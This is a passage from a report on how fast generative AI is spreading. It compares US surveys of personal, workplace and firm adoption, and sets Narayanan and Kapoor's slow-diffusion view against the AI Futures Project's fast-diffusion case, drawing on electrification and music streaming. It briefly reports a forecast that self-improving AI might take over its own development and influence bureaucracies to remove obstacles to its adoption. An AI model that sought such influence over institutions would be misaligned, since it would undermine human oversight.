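| 2025, fourth quarter | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| 2026, first quarter | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| 2026, second quarter | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

Use at work rose six times in a row, by an average of 2.4 points a quarter, and then fell by 4.7 points. Overall use fell by one point, which is small enough to be chance. The fall at work is harder to attribute to chance, because with 3,000 or more workers in each wave, random sampling would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.5 points. Summer holidays don't obviously explain it either, because use at work rose between the second and third quarters of 2025.

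However, the survey does not use a random sample, so its results can shift by more than that formula implies if a slightly different mix of people takes part. It would also be odd for a tenth of workplace users to give up within three months when overall use hardly changed. August's figure was still three points higher than a year earlier. The data show a clear rise up to the spring of 2026, but not whether it has continued. American music subscriptions also grew unusually slowly in 2014, two years before they doubled.

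Surveys by the polling company Gallup also show growth. The share of employees who used AI at work at least occasionally rose from 21% in 2023, according to KSL, to half in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Gallup's 2026 figure is higher than the 43% from Bick and colleagues in the same quarter partly because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

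### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of how many Americans use AI, made within a few months of each other, differ by more than ten percentage points. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports a poll for the research organisation Epoch AI, and Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports one by Elon University. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises answers to the Census Bureau's questions about households.

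| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | June 2025 | Anyone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |
| Pew | February 2026 | The person uses AI chatbots | 49% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | March 2026 | The person used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter 2026 | The person, aged 18 to 64, uses generative AI | 62% |
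| Elon University | May 2026 | The person used a large language model, such as ChatGPT, in the past week | 65% |

Estimates of generative AI adoption can depend heavily on the period a survey asks about. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in the early summer of 2025. They found that 63.5% had ever used generative AI and 51.8% had used it for work, but only 37.4% were active users in the week before the survey.

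But the time period each survey asked about cannot explain why Elon's figure is higher than Pew's. Pew set no time limit, so it should have counted more people, yet its figure is 16 points lower. Growth in use between February and May explains some of the gap. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, overall use rose by about four points from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

Gemini probably accounts for much of the gap between the Pew and Elon surveys, since their figures for ChatGPT nearly agree. According to eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, 44% of the adults in Pew's survey used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini. In Elon's survey, 43% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 38% had used Gemini. Google has built Gemini into its search engine and phones, and some people may count reading an AI summary above their search results as using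 Gemini. Pew found that 60% of adults read those summaries.

The Census Bureau's question counts people who may never have used AI themselves but live with someone who has. Adults aged 40 to 54 reported more household use than those aged 25 to 39, perhaps because more of them live with teenagers.

The age range surveyed also affects the estimates. Bick and colleagues leave out people over 64, who use AI much less. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 7% among people aged 65 and over. If this group makes up a little under a quarter of all adults, leaving it out raises Pew's estimate of daily use from 24% to about 29%.

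Pollsters also recruit people differently. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a panel that Ipsos recruited by choosing postal addresses at random, so people could not sign themselves up. Careless answers can inflate the figures, so Epoch AI listed a made-up AI service among the real ones in its October 2026 poll, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to have used it.

Even one company's results can change suspiciously fast. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May. Elon's polls show the same increase, but starting in early 2025. Both could be accurate only if weekly use barely grew for a year and then jumped, which is unlikely given the steady rise in the quarterly survey.

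Comparing answers to the same question over time is therefore safer than comparing different surveys, but pollsters sometimes change their questions. Pew's figure for ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, when Pew changed the question. Epoch AI polled in March, July and October 2026. In October it changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and revised the scale for how many days people had used AI, so any difference from its earlier figures may partly reflect those changes.

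### Why so few firms report using AI

Official figures for businesses are much lower. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this survey with others. At about the same time, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78% of workers worked at firms that used some kind of AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models.

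These figures can all be right, because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the Census Bureau would report 0.9% adoption, while a survey weighted by employment would show 56%. The Census Bureau's figure shows how many businesses use AI, but it is a poor guide to how many people do.

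The Census Bureau also changed its wording. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and in November it began asking about "any of its business functions". A company that used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Allen's growth figures imply that about 10% of firms were using AI in September. Firms had been adding about one percentage point a quarter, so the new question must account for most of the jump to 18%. The reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled. More than a fifth of firms expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026.

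*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the opposite. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that differences in the kinds of workers and firms explain an important share of the gaps. Use is also closely linked to whether employers encourage it.

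### How much people use AI at work

The number of people using generative AI has grown much more than the amount each of them uses it. The share of all working hours in which workers used it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. By August 2026 it had fallen to 5.3%, and the number of users had fallen too. The peak was equal to about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job. Only 39% of workers had used AI for work in the previous week, so those users averaged about six hours each.

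Estimates of daily use at work vary even more than estimates of any use. In 2025 Gallup put daily use at 8% of workers in the middle of the year and 12% in the autumn. Bick and colleagues also found 12% in November. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reported a rise from 15% to 22% between April and August in its *AI Adoption Report* (2025). Daily use grew in both the Gallup and NORC surveys, but in all three surveys most workers did not use AI every day.

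*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) describes AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations. The study also looks at particular tasks, such as drafting a report. In less than 3% of these tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it. People doing nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI, so the nature of the task cannot be the only thing limiting its use.

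Workers believe AI saves them time. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that it saved 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024. The estimate relies on people's guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI. Saving time also doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. Among the Korean workers, time saved had almost no correlation with changes in output, and Suh and Oh conclude that many took the gain as free time on the job.

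Revenue is a useful check because it reflects both the number of users and how heavily they use AI, since companies pay for some AI services by usage. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2025 at $13 billion a year, growing about 4.3-fold annually. By the end of the year it was about $21 billion. But revenue misses most free use and changes with prices.

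### How few people use agents?

There is much less evidence on agents than on chatbots. In Elon's May 2026 survey, 20% of large language model users, and 36% of those aged 18 to 29, had built their own "custom AI agent". If "users" means the 65% of adults who had used a model in the past week, about 13% of all adults had built an agent.

According to Anthropic, the share of conversations in which users gave Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software mostly used it to automate tasks. These data don't show how many people hand over work this way. Nor do they measure the use of agents, since asking a chatbot to write an entire letter would also count as handing over a whole task.

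Elon's 13% is also an imperfect measure of how many people leave an AI system to work alone. It may be too high, because a "custom agent" may be just a chatbot with saved instructions about tone or subject. It leaves out people who use agents that somebody else built, such as the coding tools that software companies give their programmers.

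## 2023–2026: What forecasters conclude from earlier adoption curves

Forecasters who look at the same surveys of chatbot use disagree about what will follow, largely because they differ on which earlier technologies, if any, AI resembles. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare it with electricity and computers, which took decades to change how firms worked. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI is too unlike those technologies for the comparison to hold. In the scenario, AI soon takes over its own development.

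### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades". They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary they reviewed in draft, lists them as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Next, individuals and firms decide whether to use those products. Last, organisations, laws and social norms change so that people can make full use of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" only for this stage. Each stage has its own speed limit,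 so better models can arrive every few months without speeding up the last stage much.

Safety is one of these limits. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep adopting AI slowly wherever mistakes are this dangerous.

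*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that earlier software has already sped up much of the work that computers do well. AI therefore often speeds up steps that were not causing delays, while the obstacles that do cause them can last for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In law, where each side tries to beat the other, faster drafting may just give both sides more documents to answer.

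In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of adoption. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They also ask whether computer simulations or different rules could shorten the trials, so their forecast depends partly on what governments decide.

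### Factories and the electric motor

The main precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners had to put the machines near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, which often meant putting up a new building.

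DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites a study by the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo, an electrical generator invented in the 1870s. According to the IMF (2025), another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, found that the gains from steam were also slow to arrive, coming only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to affect the total. Computers later required firms to reshape their administration.

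These lags are long partly because they are counted from before a usable product was available. A factory owner in 1880 could not buy cheap power from an electricity grid, and an Alabama farmer in 1936 could not buy hybrid corn bred for Alabama. Office workers already have computers and fast connections, so AI should avoid that part of the delay, though firms may still need years to reorganise.

### The case for fast diffusion

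Appel and colleagues say AI caught on quickly because it runs on equipment people already have, anyone who can type or speak can use it without special training, and it keeps improving. By contrast, electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households, and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most homes. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of employees at work in a third of the time personal computers took, although the latest figure is a little lower.

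*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look instead at the most cautious. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire technicians and train its staff, but its doctors can already type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what they have missed. Many people use chatbots at work against company policy. The AI Futures Project thinks this happens because a chatbot is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

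*Lab vs. Life* describes how competition could spread this behaviour. Start-ups, or countries with little regulation, might adopt AI quickly and beat more cautious rivals, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. This can only happen where rivals exist. A slow law firm may lose clients to a faster one, but airlines cannot switch to another air traffic control system.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters far more than adoption by others. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. In 2025 the group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It expected the resulting systems to help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that happens, earlier adoption curves will be a poor guide, because earlier technologies such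 as the electric motor could not remove obstacles to their own adoption.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what to count. Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion", because hundreds of millions of people may have access to a new ability without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted in their original essay that the 40% of American adults who used generative AI in August 2024 did so for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They suggested that AI might be spreading much more slowly by that measure than the personal computer did.

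That is plausible even with the newer, higher estimates of hours. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, a quarter of American workers used a computer at work. If they spent a quarter of their working time on it, computers took up 6.25% of all working hours, about the same as generative AI at its peak in the spring of 2026. Secretaries who typed all day would have raised the average, but the 1984 survey recorded only whether people used a computer, so the true figure is unknown.

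The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It suggests that the amount people will pay may be a simpler measure. Hours will also become less informative if agents spread, because an agent that works alone for an afternoon takes little of its user's time.

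Each side also cites a survey of doctors. The AI Futures Project points to one in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably measured different things, since "clinical decisions" could include anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. Neither survey shows whether hospitals have changed how they work.

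According to OECD figures in Gibson (2026), *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, the rate of AI use among large firms is over double the rate for firms in general. Appel and colleagues at Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses, found a reason why firms may be slow to adopt it. An AI system needs the right background information for complex work, and some firms would have to spend heavily on modernising their data and reorganising before they could supply it. On this point, their evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

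Forecasters disagree most deeply about AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that today's figures can settle the disagreement, because both sides can explain them. Fast uptake suggests that the barriers to adoption are low. The lack of a clear economic effect could mean that firms are slow to change, or that AI is at the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before output rises.

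Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues are now testing how close AI is to doing that by giving AI agents open-ended research to do. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work.

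### Testing the comparison with music

Consumer chatbots have spread much as Napster did, while AI inside organisations looks more like licensed streaming, which could not spread without other people's consent. Forecasters can check, one at a time, the causes that best explain how digital music spread.

Negotiating licences with every major label delayed Spotify's American launch by almost three years. OpenAI needed no such agreement before it opened ChatGPT to the public. Consent matters more inside organisations. An employee can paste a paragraph into a chatbot without asking anyone, but a hospital has to agree before an AI system can read its patients' records, and regulators may have to approve what the system does with them. Hospitals fear errors, so they should become more willing to agree as AI systems get more reliable, whereas a better free streaming service was a bigger threat to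 record labels because they feared it would replace sales.

Spotify's free tier is the closest match to ChatGPT, which was free from its first day. The free tier brought Spotify 1.4 million American users in about ten weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far ahead of Spotify and Netflix, because it compares a free service open to everyone with services that restricted who could join. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. The chart also stops after two months, which is too soon for people to have changed how they work.

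However, they overstate the case when they argue that ChatGPT's growth then slowed sharply, based on a rise from 100 million users to 200 million a year later. The first number is an estimate of monthly users, and OpenAI's count of weekly users tripled in the 13 months to December 2024.

Consumer chatbots also had an advantage in complementary products, since most users already had a device and a connection. Many firms lack organised data and procedures that incorporate AI, and they cannot buy those ready-made. Streaming services benefited from smartphones that people had bought for other reasons, but firms may have to organise their data and change their procedures specifically for AI.

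Price seems to matter less to businesses that already use AI. Appel and colleagues found that companies building Claude into their own software used it most for tasks that tended to cost more, and were only weakly sensitive to price. A low price had not helped Yahoo's music service much either. But the companies in Anthropic's data had already decided to pay, so the data is weak evidence about those that had not.

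In TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed slow adoption to habit. In music, attachment to old collections did little to stop people trying Spotify. The use of ChatGPT's thinking models suggests that individual habits can also change quickly. Hardly anyone chose those models from a menu, but their use rose dramatically when GPT-5, released in August 2025, began switching to them automatically. Habits written into contracts, job descriptions and professional training are probably harder to change.

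The comparison with music is weakest on product quality. A song on Rhapsody in 2002 was the same recording that Spotify offered in 2011, though it had become easier to find and play. AI systems, by contrast, can do more each year. Griliches found that better hybrids could raise the ceiling on adoption of hybrid corn, and better models may likewise attract people who had no use for AI. AI use is therefore less likely to level off at about 30% of adults, as e-book use did, and in the United States it has already passed that level.

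### What an adoption curve cannot settle

A forecast based on an earlier technology depends mostly on which one the forecaster picks as the model for AI, and the analogy itself cannot show that the choice is right. File sharing reached a tenth of Americans in about four years, music subscriptions took 19 years to equal half the number of households, and factories took nearly 50 to reorganise around electricity. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is true, but a fast start would not prove that AI is abnormal either.

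The early counts of music subscriptions were not enough to show where subscriptions would level off, and the same is still true of the counts for AI, even though most working-age Americans now use it. The table shows logistic curves fitted to the nine quarterly figures for any use of generative AI from the third quarter of 2024 to August 2026. The figures come from the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, and the curves were fitted by the same method as for subscriptions.

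| Assumed ceiling (share of adults aged 18–64) | Typical error, 2024–2026 | Forecast for the third quarter of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 points | 70% |
| 80% | 0.8 points | 77% |
| 100% | 0.9 points | 88% |

The three curves fit almost equally well, and the differences between them are much smaller than the noise in the survey. Yet their forecasts for 2030 are up to 18 points apart. All three also assume that nobody's use is temporary. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, instead describe use over time as

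A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

Here N₀ is the use from curiosity at launch, which fades at rate α, and U is the lasting use that grows at rate β because the product is helpful. If curiosity fades faster than lasting use grows, total use can dip before it rises again. Early data alone give poor estimates of α and β, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. The paper's main data series is synthetic, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure real AI use. A forecaster looking at the fall in workplace use in August 2026 would still have the same difficulty telling whether it was a temporary dip or a ceiling.

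User numbers are also a poor guide to economic effects. Napster had millions of users but earned the record labels nothing. By 2024, Americans had 100 million music subscriptions, but the industry's revenue was still below its 1999 level after adjusting for inflation.

Research on AI and productivity shows that using AI does not always raise output. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which management consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks beyond them. In a 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason for caution about national estimates of the time AI saves, which rely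 on workers' own guesses.

Danish data up to early 2024, which also predate today's models, showed minimal effects on the wider economy. More recently, Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford University's long-running AI100 study had concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". The history of electricity suggests that poor returns so far do not rule out large ones later.

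### The record of AI adoption forecasts

Market researchers in 2001 gave figures for music subscriptions that others could later check. The best-known forecasts about AI's spread are much vaguer, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The table lists some of the forecasts, their dates and their status in December 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
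|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The Pentagon signs contracts with leading AI companies in late 2026 | Happened in the summer of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | The time people spend using AI will rise quickly | From 4.1% of US working hours in late 2024 to 6.3% in spring 2026, then 5.3% in August |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI starts improving itself within 2 to 10 years | Due between 2027 and 2035 |
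| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Transformative effects take decades | Not yet due |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 | The world in 2027 will look much like 2025 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI more than a year earlier than in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The contracts are only a first step towards adoption and do not show how much the armed forces use AI.

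Its forecast about time spent using AI has held up reasonably well. Hours of use at work grew by about half in a year and a half, and even after falling in August they were nearly 30% higher than in late 2024. Whether that counts as "quickly" is a matter of opinion. The group was less careful when it listed high rates of AI use among doctors, lawyers and programmers and wrote that these numbers were "the lowest they will ever be". The next surveys may well show higher figures, but August's fall in workplace use shows that such numbers can also go down.

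Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for 2027 is hard to score because they gave no measure of how closely that year should resemble the one they compared it with. They reject detailed scenarios because they think people and institutions can still choose very different futures. That is reasonable, but it makes their view difficult to prove wrong for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether anyone can forecast how society will respond to AI. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One essay is a small sample, but Jupiter's forecasts for music went wrong in a similar way. The firm was right that songs would move online but badly wrong about how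 people would choose to pay for them.

Whether even a precise forecast proves correct can depend on how adoption is measured. Suppose someone had predicted in 2024 that most businesses would use AI by the end of 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several measures. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide McKinsey survey in May and June 2026 said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Among American businesses in the payment records of the finance company Ramp, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. The forecast would be correct by both measures, but the Census Bureau, which counts every firm equally, however small, found that only about 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025. McKinsey's respondents often work for very large organisations, and Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new software, so the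 Census figure is the best guide to the typical business.

*Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) reports a similar problem for workers, with estimates of AI use at work ranging from about 5% to 40% across 16 surveys.

Longer-range forecasts depend even more on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier than before. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the 69-year gap is hard to take literally as a forecast of slow diffusion, because rewording the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

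In November 2025 members of both camps published a joint essay, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agreed that AI could have an economic impact comparable to the internet's and still fail at routine real-world tasks in 2029. If both camps expect this, adoption figures for the next three years will do little to show which is right.
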